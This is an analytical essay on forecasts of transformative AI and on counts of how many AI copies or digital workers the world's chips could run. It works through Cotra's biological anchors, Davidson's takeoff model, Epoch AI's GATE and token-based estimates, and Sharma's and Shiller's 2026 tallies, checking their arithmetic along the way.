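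Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, rejects the shortest horizon because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being AGI. But the length of the tasks a model can do is different from the length of the examples it learned from. If models trained mostly to predict the next word can work for hours, long tasks may not need long training examples, which would favour the anchors that require less training compute.

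### When developers could afford the training

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. She also expected better algorithms to reduce the amount of computation needed, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to Astral Codex Ten, though only up to a limit. While spending is still growing, these assumptions multiply to

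1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3 = 2.4 times a year

Cotra forecast a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten article.

In Grace's table, the hourly cost of 10^16 FLOP/s hardware, the same figure as Cotra's R, fell to a person's hourly wage in 2019. Cotra's median for transformative AI is 2052, 33 years later. Transformative AI requires more than affordable hardware, but most of the delay comes from the cost of training.

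*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports that Cotra moved her median for transformative AI to 2040 in August 2022. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she had come to think that training on short examples might be enough. She had also lowered the bar for calling AI transformative, which accounts for part of the change.

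### From a training run to a headcount

The larger a training run of a given length, the larger the hardware overhang it leaves, as in the example from *Counting AGIs*. Suppose a developer spends 10^30 FLOP on training over 10^7 seconds, or about four months. The computers must deliver

10^30 FLOP / 10^7 seconds = 10^23 FLOP/s

If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the same computers can then run

10^23 / 10^15 = 10^8 copies

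In general, if T is the training compute in FLOP and t is the length of the run in seconds, the headcount is

N = T / (t × R)

With Cotra's R of 10^16 and a run of the same length, the short-horizon anchor also gives 100 million copies. The lifetime anchor gives 100,000, and the medium-horizon anchor gives 300 billion, dozens of times the number of people alive. A model that is harder to train arrives later, but more copies of it can run, because its developer must first assemble far more hardware.

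In Cotra's formula, T is R multiplied by the total subjective seconds of training, so R cancels out of the headcount:

N = subjective seconds of training / actual seconds of training

In the short-horizon example, the model gets 7 × 10^14 subjective seconds of experience, or about 22 million years, during 10^7 actual seconds of training. The computers therefore run it at 70 million times human speed in total, so after training they can run 70 million copies at human speed. The brain figure still matters indirectly, because a larger model needs more experience.

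This count assumes that the developer stops training and runs the finished model on every chip, although it will probably want some chips for the next training run. If the chips spend half as much of their time on useful work when running the model as when training it, the count halves. Spreading the same training over a longer period also lowers the count, because a run that takes ten times as long needs a tenth of the chips.

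### Effective compute in Davidson's model

Cotra extrapolated hardware and software progress as separate trends that AI does not affect. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) describes a model in which AI systems that can do only some tasks already contribute to research. Better chips and software then make possible more capable systems, which contribute more. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of mental work to doing all of it.

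Forecasters such as Davidson combine the two kinds of progress in one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

Software efficiency here is the gain since a base year such as 2020, while s compares a program with the brain. Cotra's model of 2020 has a software efficiency of 1 by definition but an s of 0.1. If later programmers reduced its R from 10^16 to 10^15, its software efficiency would be 10 and its s would be 1.

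*Counting AGIs* used a projection of 3.88 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest possible training run in 2027. If algorithms make training three times as efficient every year, then seven years of progress since 2020 multiply this by 3^7, or about 2,200:

3.88 × 10^27 × 2,187 = 8.5 × 10^30 effective FLOP

This nearly reaches the 10^31 of Cotra's short-horizon anchor. The physical run alone is more than 2,000 times too small.

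Davidson needs separate computing requirements for training a system and for running it. The training requirement determines when a developer can first produce AGI, which he defines as AI that can readily do virtually all the mental tasks people do. The running requirement determines how many copies the available chips support. If AI can do half of all tasks but there is only enough computing for one copy, it cannot replace the people who do those tasks. With both requirements, his model can predict the first year the world can run any given number of AGIs. He likes to use the first year it can run 10 billion as a marker for when AI collectively outthinks humanity by a wide margin.

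Davidson mainly measures takeoff by the time it takes AI to go from being able to automate 20% of mental tasks to 100%, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Able to automate" includes having enough chips to replace all the workers involved. If two forecasts have the same training requirement, AGI arrives later in the one with the faster takeoff, because less capable systems have done less to speed up the research.

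Davidson does not include the price of running AI when he measures which tasks it can do. He expected AI to be cheaper than a person at any task it could do. An Nvidia A100 chip delivered around 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $1 an hour to rent, so matching a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $10 an hour. But the $10 figure assumes an s of 1. With Cotra's R of 10^16, the hourly cost is $100, the same as the wage AI Impacts used, so the machine is no cheaper than a person. Davidson acknowledged that the first systems able to do a task might be expensive to run, and that strong demand could raise chip prices.

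### GATE: splitting computing between training and work

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts effective compute into a model of the whole economy. Investors can spend money on chips, on research into better chips or on research into better software. If H is the number of FLOP a year that a dollar of hardware provides and S is software efficiency, then the price of one effective FLOP a year is

1 / (H × S)

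*GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 chip to set H. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so a dollar buys roughly 10^18 FLOP a year. Progress in H applies only to newly bought chips, so it enlarges the population of digital workers only as fast as factories can make those chips. Progress in S also improves every chip already installed, so new software can enlarge that population overnight.

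Dividing a budget by the price of a chip overstates how much usable computing the budget buys, because large clusters also need cooling, power supplies, fast connections and specialised staff. Chips also get more expensive if the whole world tries to buy more at once, because suppliers cannot keep up. *GATE* also allows for chips wearing out or becoming obsolete quickly, and for a physical limit on how much heat the world's computers can give off. The hardware-only formula includes none of these costs and limits. Its u covers only idle capacity in chips already installed.

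The model then divides effective compute between training AI and running it. More training lets AI do more kinds of tasks, while the compute used to run it mainly determines how many AI workers there are.

Developers can also use extra computing when they run a model to make up for less training, for example by letting it reason for longer or try several answers. *GATE* expresses this as

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × ι^(1/m)

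where ι is how many times more computing the model uses at runtime, and m, which is between 1 and 2, measures how poor a substitute this is for training. If a model trained on 10^30 FLOP uses 100 times as much computing when it runs, and m is 2, it performs like a model trained on 10^31 FLOP.

This improvement reduces the number of copies that can run. A developer with enough computing for 100 million copies can run only 1 million if each uses 100 times more. AI could then pass Davidson's test, which is whether it can do a task, years before there were enough chips to replace everyone who does that task. Most techniques can shift only a factor of 10 to 100 in computing between training and running, so further improvement requires a larger training run.

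### How fast software improves

The estimate Cotra researched least was the rate of algorithmic progress, or how quickly the computation needed for a given result falls. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs from different years until each matched AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012. The best program of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on improving results on a well-defined image test, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a system that did not exist.

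Her estimate was too cautious. Astral Codex Ten uses estimates from Epoch AI in which algorithms became three times as efficient each year, instead of 1.3 times. It attributes the error mainly to AlexNet being an easy target, where researchers had already found most of the savings, while harder tasks had more room for improvement. The studies that *GATE* cites find that the required computation halves every 9 to 16 months, so efficiency improves by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 each year.

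More recent estimates are higher. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues gave rates of about three and about six times a year from different studies. That month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated 16 to 60 times a year for catching up with an existing capability.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know what to aim for and can train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. A catch-up rate therefore measures how quickly the resources needed to match an existing capability fall, while the best systems may advance much more slowly.

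The table shows how much the choice of rate matters by compounding each rate from 2020 to 2027 and applying the result to the same training run of 3.88 × 10^27 physical FLOP.

| Improvement per year | Gain over seven years | Effective FLOP, by the standards of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 6 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 3 times | 2,200 | 8 × 10^30 |
| 6 times | 280,000 | 10^33 |
| 16 times | 270 million | 10^36 |
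| 60 times | 2.8 trillion | 10^40 |

The first row is around Cotra's lifetime anchor, and the last is only a factor of ten below her evolution anchor. The last two rows use a catch-up rate in a formula meant for new capabilities, so they are not believable as measures of progress at the frontier.

The rate also accounts for much of the error in Cotra's date. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and her medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34, about 11.5 powers of ten more. If effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year, it reaches that level in 30 years, around 2050. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and her other assumptions are unchanged, effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year and the date is about 2035. Epoch AI's estimates for all the inputs give 10.7-fold growth a year and a date of 2031.

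These sums are simpler than Cotra's model, but they agree well with the published results. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and that Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2030 when John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it. It also says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year. That figure is probably a mistake, at least for Cotra, because the article gives the same number for the actual growth of physical compute alone, and growth at that rate would close the gap by about 2041.

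The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast. The recent data show that Cotra's inputs were too low, but they can't show that 3 × 10^34 effective FLOP is enough for AGI. The calculation also assumes that developers keep increasing their spending at the recent pace. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using a range of rates would have given early dates a higher probability.

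All of these rates concern training. Applying them to a headcount requires assuming that R falls as fast as the cost of training.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, that forecasts of this kind fail whatever numbers go into them. Evolution and engineers work in different ways and under different constraints, so he saw no reason to expect a machine of a different design to need about as much computation as a brain. He also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete before the predicted date. Astral Codex Ten compares this to flight, because nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but engineers could in 1920, and nobody could have forecast that change by assuming a steady gain in efficiency.

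Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late, even though earlier forecasts based on the brain, such as Moravec's, had tended to predict AI too early. According to Astral Codex Ten, he answered that Moravec had left out training. Cotra included it, but Yudkowsky thought new methods would probably bring AI sooner than her anchors implied.

Cotra's assumption that a machine would need about ten times a brain's computing rests partly on evidence from other technologies. Paul Christiano, who advised her on the report, had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. If AI follows the same pattern, the brain is some guide to how much computing a machine of a different design would need. But a ratio for energy use need not hold for computation, and Christiano's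 range is wide even for the things he compared.

A better reply is that the anchors can serve as upper limits. If evolution produced human intelligence with 10^41 FLOP and no foresight, engineers should be able to manage with that much or less. Cotra thought it very likely that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough. Holden Karnofsky, a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used her work this way on his blog, Cold Takes, pointing out that even the most demanding anchors might become affordable this century if her trends continued. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't defeat this argument, because a better design would only bring the date forward. But the argument depends on computing continuing to get cheaper, and the blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's forecast rested mostly on this assumption. An upper limit also doesn't help in choosing between 2030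 and 2050.

By 2026, the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. Progress had come mostly from more computing and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra's method assumed. Astral Codex Ten still credits him with predicting the direction of her error. He had argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first, so AI would come early either way.

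This record supports Cotra's use of effective compute more than her use of the brain. The growth rates come from data on chips, spending and algorithms, and can be measured without neuroscience. The brain matters for estimating how much compute is required, a level no one has yet reached. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the neural-network anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. That makes the forecast less sensitive to the evolution and genome anchors, but more dependent on the brain figure.

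Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure, though they allow that AGI might need far less. They treat software as a chance of success instead of a cost. They give a 60% chance that researchers find the necessary algorithms by 2043 and, if they do, a 40% chance that they also find a way for AI to learn faster than people do. They put the chance that running AGI costs less than $25 an hour at 16%, and seven further conditions reduce the total to 0.4%. In Cotra's formula, their brain figure would raise even the short-horizon training run to between 10^40 and 10^42 FLOP, around the level of her evolution anchor.

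## Two tallies from 2026: the world's chips divided by one brain

Cotra and Davidson used the brain figure to estimate how large a training run would have to be. Two papers from 2026 return to a simpler calculation, dividing the total capacity of the world's AI chips by that of one brain. Sharma works out the chips' capacity from the electricity they use and gets 180,000 to 1.1 million brains for 2024. Shiller starts from chip sales and asks what share of the chips might run artificial minds. He also tries dividing by a small language model instead of a brain, which raises one of his counts for 2030 from 62,000 to 44 million.

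### From electricity to operations per second

The title of Sharma's paper refers to Nikolai Kardashev, an astronomer who proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they command. Sharma asks how much computing each rank could support. His estimate for 2024 starts from the International Energy Agency's finding that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, or 47 billion watts on average.

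Some of that power never reaches a computer. Sharma assumes that a data centre draws 1.3 watts for every watt its computers use, because of cooling and losses in power conversion. He then assumes that AI accounts for 5% to 30% of the computing, with the rest going to video, payments and ordinary business software. Finally he multiplies by his efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule:

47 billion watts / 1.3 = 36 billion watts

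36 billion watts × 5% to 30% = 1.8 to 11 billion watts

1.8 to 11 billion watts × 10^12 FLOP per joule = 1.8 to 11 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The sixfold range comes entirely from the AI share, which Sharma describes as poorly constrained. The calculation also has two smaller problems. His efficiency figure already allows for cooling, so dividing by 1.3 counts cooling twice and makes the result about a quarter too low. He also chose that figure for 2026 but applied it to the chips of 2024, many of which were older and used more energy per operation, which makes the result too high.

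The choice of number format matters more than either problem. The supercomputer El Capitan performs 5.9 × 10^10 FLOP per joule in 64-bit arithmetic. At that efficiency, the same electricity would yield one-seventeenth as much computing.

Counting chips gives a similar result. AI Impacts estimated the peak capacity of the world's GPUs and TPUs at 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in early 2023. If that stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, and did useful work 30% of the time, it delivered about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s in mid-2024, which is in the middle of Sharma's range.

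### From operations to brains

Dividing by 10^16 FLOP/s per brain gives 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Sharma doesn't print this result. He gives only a wider range, 10^5 to 10^7, which he says reflects the uncertainty in the brain figure. His own inputs give a different lower end:

1.8 × 10^21 / 10^17 = 18,000 brains

1.1 × 10^22 / 10^15 = 11 million brains

The upper end is right, but the lower end should be about 2 × 10^4, a fifth of what he states. He also describes the midpoint as about a million brains, comparable to the population of a large city, but the logarithmic midpoint of the corrected range is about 450,000.

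His projection for 2030 is harder to reproduce. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours by then, and Sharma expects AI's share to be between 20% and 60%. With his other values unchanged, that gives 1.7 to 5 million brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each, but he projects 10 million to 100 million. Assuming that a brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s would give the lower half of his range, and the upper half would also require more efficient chips.

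Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma writes that the Earth of 2025 already supplies "tens of millions" of brain-equivalents. This matches a hypothetical case in one of his tables, where AI uses 1% of the world's energy and supports 20 million brains. All data centres together used about 0.24%. Quoting "tens of millions" as existing capacity overstates his calculation for 2024 by a factor of about 20 to 100.

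Energy could still become a constraint. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, a brain-equivalent of 10^16 FLOP/s takes 10,000 watts, while a human brain runs on about 20. Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition, because the world's energy supply could support far more of it than people now use. This holds for present use, but at this efficiency the world's entire energy supply would run only 2 billion brain-equivalents, about one for every four people alive. Sharma's scenario of one each for 10 billion people requires chips ten times as efficient and half the world's energy.

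### Why the count is a yardstick and may not be a ceiling

Sharma uses the brain-equivalent only as a unit of comparison, and its size is less certain than his central value suggests. His range for one brain's computing capacity usually ends at 10^17 FLOP/s, but his discussion of uncertainty extends it to 10^18, which would cut the lowest count for 2024 to 1,800 brains. After also accounting for uncertainty in AI's share of computing, he expects his counts to be reliable only to within a factor of 30 to 100 either way.

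His remark that most computing isn't cognition doesn't apply to his 2024 figure, because he had already excluded video and payments when he multiplied by the AI share. A better reason to call the counts ceilings is that many of the programs run on AI chips in 2024 could not do most of what a person can.

Sharma's figure is a ceiling on physical computing, but it is a ceiling on cognitive work only if no program can do a person's work with less computation than the brain uses. At 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, a million brain-equivalents of hardware could then do at most a million people's work, because s couldn't exceed 1. For narrow tasks, some programs already use less computation than the brain. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of OpenAI's digital workers was about 70 times the number of brain-equivalents in the same chips, even at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

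### Five futures for chip production

Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, submitted his paper in December 2025. He wants to know how many "digital minds" there could be by 2050. By this he means AI systems that show several of five traits, which are lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He leaves open whether such systems would be conscious. One of his two methods is a hardware calculation:

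number of minds = capacity of all AI chips × share that runs digital minds / FLOP/s per mind

To estimate capacity, he starts with Nvidia's announcement that it had sold its whole year's output of Blackwell chips, 3.5 million. He guesses that these made up 75% of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia supplied 80% of the world's, which would make the world's yearly output equivalent to 5 or 6 million Blackwell chips. He puts their combined peak at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is about 2.2 × 10^15 per chip, which matches the speed he lists for a B200 in a 32-bit format with reduced precision. The same chip does about eight times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so the choice of format alone could change every later total eightfold.

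Shiller then describes five scenarios. In the lowest, chips never improve and factories never expand. The stock still grows for some years, because chips work for about five years, after which a third of those remaining drop out of use each year.

| Scenario | Eventual gain in FLOP/s per dollar | Yearly chip output, measured by spending | Stock in 2030 (FLOP/s) | Stock in 2050 (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
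| Highly conservative | None | As in 2025 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Rather conservative | 4 times | 3 times | 2.7 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Moderate | 16 times | 10 times, or $1 trillion | 6.2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Rather optimistic | 64 times | 25 times, or $2.5 trillion | 7.1 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| Highly optimistic | 512 times | 50 times, or $5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

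The totals don't quite match the gains. In the moderate scenario, a 16-fold gain combined with ten times the spending should raise the lowest stock 160-fold, to 1.6 × 10^25 in 2050, which is half the figure he lists.

Shiller calls the scenarios lower bounds because they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design. Even the highest, the highly optimistic scenario, looks low for 2030. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from his 2025 total, it would reach 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s in 2030, nearly five times that scenario's figure.

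The supply of electricity might prevent that. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could run about 10^23 FLOP/s of present chips at peak. Sharma's estimate of chip efficiency gives a lower figure for the same electricity, about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, mostly because he discounts for the time chips spend waiting. The chip stock in the moderate projection for 2030 would need about 6% of the world's electricity with present chips, or just over 1% if efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, as Shiller says it has.

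### How much of it would run minds

Shiller considers shares from 0.001% to 10%. The high end might apply if imitating the human brain, or training on what people produce, turns out to be one of the best ways to build general AI. The low end might apply if digital minds are a niche product that supervises specialised tools, which do most of the computing. He finds 0.001% to 0.1% most plausible and admits that the limits of the range "aren't particularly principled".

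The totals are peak rates, so the share also has to account for wasted capacity. If chips do useful work 30% of the time, a share of 10% of peak means a third of all useful AI computing goes to digital minds.

Sharma's calculation doesn't include the share of computing that runs minds. He counts everything AI chips do, including training and image recognition, as though all of it could run minds. This is why Shiller can arrive at fewer brains from far more hardware. Shiller's moderate estimate of computing capacity in 2030 is 56 to 340 times Sharma's figure for 2024, but it supports only 62,000 minds if 0.01% of it runs minds and each needs as much computing as a whole brain.

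### Brains, mice and language models as units

Shiller converts computing capacity into a number of minds by dividing it by a benchmark, as earlier writers did, "in the absence of any better strategy". His main benchmark is Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole brain.

A mind may not need the whole brain. The cerebellum holds a large fraction of the brain's neurons, but Shiller considers it largely irrelevant to having a mind, and people born with only one half of the cerebral cortex can function normally. He therefore suggests 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the parts that matter and uses 10^14. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, and he scales the human figure down to 10^12 for it. His table of units instead lists the mouse at 7 × 10^13, which is close to his figure for the parts of the human brain that matter and is probably a mistake.

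His other units come from Llama, a family of language models that Meta released for anyone to run. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, and Shiller treats 100 tokens as a second of a mind's activity. For Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, this gives

2 × 7 billion × 100 = 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s

For Llama-3 405B, with 405 billion parameters, the same formula gives 8.1 × 10^13, but he lists 8 × 10^14, which is about ten times too high. With the correct figure, the larger model is slightly below the thinking part of the brain instead of close to the whole brain.

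The table divides the same computing capacity by each unit. That capacity is 6.16 × 10^19 FLOP/s, the 0.01% of the moderate 2030 stock that is running minds.

| Unit | FLOP/s per mind | Minds running at once in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10^15 | 62,000 |
| Llama-3 405B, as listed | 8 × 10^14 | 77,000 |
| Thinking part of the brain | 10^14 | 620,000 |
| Llama-3 405B, recalculated | 8.1 × 10^13 | 760,000 |
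| Llama-2 7B | 1.4 × 10^12 | 44 million |
| Mouse brain, scaled by neurons | 10^12 | 62 million |

Across all his scenarios and shares, the whole-brain and Llama-2 7B units give from 780 minds to 76 billion in 2030. Forecasts of chip production account for only a factor of 14 in that range, while the choice of unit accounts for a factor of about 700 and the share for a factor of 10,000, so better data on chips would hardly narrow it. By 2050 the scenarios differ 30,000-fold, and chip production matters as much as the unit or the share.

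### What changes when the unit is a language model

The 62,000 brains are a hardware-only count. Dividing by Llama-2 7B resembles the software-included count, C × u / R, but the R in Shiller's calculation belongs to software that nobody has written. Shiller does not think that Llama-2 7B is a digital mind, or that 44 million copies of it would be 44 million minds. He thinks current language models lack agency and coherence over time. He supposes that these failings come from how developers design and train the models, and that a better program of the same size could be a mind. If a digital mind has to match a whole brain of 10^15 FLOP/s, that better program would have an s of about 700.

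Shiller has some evidence that less computing could be enough. Small models can do many things that no animal can, and they have improved without getting bigger. Future ones could also look up facts in a database instead of storing them. But this evidence concerns language, which models learn from huge amounts of text. It is much weaker evidence about lasting goals and independent action, which the models lack and which may require the extra computing.

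His definition also requires less than a person's abilities. A virtual pet with a stable character can qualify, and may well run on 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The 44 million could therefore be a fair estimate of how many simple minds the chips can hold, but it is a poor guide to how many people's work they could do. Comparing it with a count in brains is misleading because the minds being counted differ in what they can do as well as in how much computing they use.

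The figure of 100 tokens a second is another assumption about software. At the speed of human speech, three to four tokens a second, Llama-2 7B would need a thirtieth as much computing, and the same chips could run more than a billion copies. But a mind might need far more than 100 tokens of silent reasoning for each second of useful thought, which would lower the count.

### Starting from what people want

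Shiller's other estimate starts from demand for products rather than from chips. He lists products that might contain digital minds, such as virtual friends, tutors, employees and robot pets, and estimates how many people or companies would want each. For robot pets, he gives a 50% chance that nobody ever makes a good enough one. If somebody does, it goes on sale around 2028 to 2032 to a market of 5% to 25% of the world's pet owners. Between 0.25% and 2% of that market buys one at first, and that share then grows to a limit of 10% to 30%. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and records how many pets result.

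Shiller's median estimate, the sum of the medians for each product, is 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The mean for 2030 is 265 million, about 55 times the median. A product that will probably not exist by a given year has a median of zero, however many people might buy it if it did. Virtual employees and researchers, which may turn out not to be minds in his sense, therefore contribute far more to the mean than to the median.

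In his summary, Shiller lists these medians alongside hardware counts of 44 million for 2030 and 2.3 billion for 2050. Both hardware counts use Llama-2 7B and a share of 0.01%, and on those assumptions they look fairly close to the medians. With the whole brain as the unit, the 2050 count falls to 3.3 million, which is no longer close to the median.

The hardware method counts minds running at the same moment, while the demand method also counts idle ones, which are the majority. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for six hours a week. If all 4.8 million minds in 2030 were active that much, about 170,000 would be running at any time.

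If each of those 170,000 needed as much computing as a brain, together they would take up 0.03% of the moderate stock. So for the median estimate, Shiller is right that a shortage of chips is unlikely to limit the number of digital minds, with either unit. But his high estimate for 2050, which assumes that every product reaches the top of its range, is 91 billion minds, many of them employees who work around the clock or researchers who think at ten times human speed. Running them all at once would take 0.4% of the moderate stock if each needs as much computing as Llama-2 7B, but nearly three times all the AI chips in the world if each needs as much as a brain.

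## Counting workers from the models that already run

Shiller used small language models as a unit although he didn't think any existing one was a mind. A count of digital workers also takes a language model as its unit, but here the model is one that companies already run, and the count is of work. It needs no brain figure, only the number of tokens that a company's chips produce and the number that corresponds to a person's work:

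N = tokens per second from the chips / tokens per second of one person's work

This is the software-included count, C × u / R, with R written as FLOP per token times tokens per second. The FLOP per token follows from the size of the model, but the tokens per second are about as hard to estimate as the brain figure was.

### One rack of chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the output of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips, when it runs the open model Kimi K2.6. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP. The rack's peak is 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, so in principle it could process

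7.2 × 10^17 / 6.4 × 10^10 = 11 million tokens per second

Epoch AI estimates that the rack would write only 400,000 tokens a second for users. This is below the peak partly because the rack also has to read what users send. In the basic case, a user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, so the rack processes nine tokens for each one it writes. In total, it processes 3.6 million tokens a second, about a third of the peak.

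Memory accounts for much of the rest. The chips can read a prompt all at once, but they write an answer one token at a time. When the rack serves about 100 users or more, the chips have to fetch all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory for each step, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds regardless of how many more users there are. Output therefore rises as more users share each step, until arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users. Epoch AI estimated how far real machines fall short of this ideal by fitting its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. The runs came from InferenceX, a collection of tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

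The other number describes a person. In its estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. The rack then does the work of

400,000 / 8.3 = 48,000 people

The rack would run at most about 11,000 separate copies, not 48,000, because Epoch AI requires at least 35 tokens a second for each user. Each copy would think at least four times as fast as a person.

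Another way to convert tokens into workers is to compare the tokens a model uses on a task with the time a person takes. METR, a research group, measures how long software tasks take people and tests whether AI systems can do them. On these tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work. At that rate, the rack does the work of only 1,400 to 14,000 people. This assumes that Kimi K2.6 uses as many tokens as GPT-5, which is a guess, though the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

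The length of the prompt matters as much as the conversion. The table extends the calculation to all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Tokens in the prompt | Output tokens per second | Workers at thinking speed | Workers at 100,000 tokens per hour of work | Workers at 1 million tokens per hour of work |
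|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 720 million | 72 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 720 million | 220 million | 22 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 60 million | 18 million | 1.8 million |

The highest count is over 1,300 times the lowest, although the chips and the model are the same in every row. The bottom row is the most relevant to whole jobs because an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools) carries a growing record of what it has read and done. In coding sessions, that record can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens.

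### OpenAI's 7 million workers

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI, by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla, uses both conversions. They put OpenAI's total computing capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and assumed that 44% of it ran finished models. After a discount for idle capacity, that share could do about 10^25 FLOP a day. They guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion parameters per token, which gives 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

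A second estimate comes from usage data. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that calls the model directly, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

Dividing this by 240,000 tokens per working day gives 80 million workers. Using the rate from METR's tasks instead gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Mixing the two produced the median of 7 million and its very wide interval. One worker here means eight hours of human work a day. Since the chips run around the clock, only about 2.3 million of the 7 million would be working at any moment.

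The article is inconsistent about its result. Its abstract gives "tens of millions" of workers, and the text describes the estimate as 500 times larger than a brain-based count of 100,000, but 7 million is only 70 times larger. Both statements would fit a median of about 50 million, so they may be left over from an earlier draft.

The same method gives a rough figure for the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts global AI computing capacity at around 20 million H100 equivalents. If 44% of that capacity ran models as productive as GPT-5, it would supply about 130 million workers.

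Some of this output would not replace human work. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI estimates that 130 million of these are output, much of it probably summaries for search results. That equals the output of 16 million people at human thinking speed, but few people would otherwise be employed to write search summaries.

### Counting copies and agents

AI 2027 forecasts that a million copies of an AI model will be running at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Each copy produces 500 words a second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words a second. Epoch AI's figure for a person is 380 words a minute, or about 6.3 a second. At that speed, the same copies would equal 79 million people instead of 50 million.

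Each worker counted in AI 2027 is a superintelligent system that does AI research, and the count depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency before the end of 2027. AI 2027 allocates 6% of the leading company's computing to running copies of this system, 35% to the experiments they design, and 20% to generating training data. If all the company's chips ran copies, the count would be about 17 times higher, but none would be left for experiments.

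*Counting AGIs* quotes an older estimate that GPT-4's developer could run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel, each producing 10 words a second. By AI 2027's measure, each copy thought at exactly human speed, but GPT-4 was still not a substitute for 300,000 employees.

Very fast copies also need different hardware or software from ordinary ones. At AI 2027's speed of 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second, a copy has 1.5 milliseconds for each token. Epoch AI estimated from SemiAnalysis's test runs that each step has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds, which limits a copy on present racks to 200 tokens a second. If a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them together, the speed can roughly triple, to 600. These racks therefore could not quite reach AI 2027's speed with Kimi K2.6, even before counting the time to move data.

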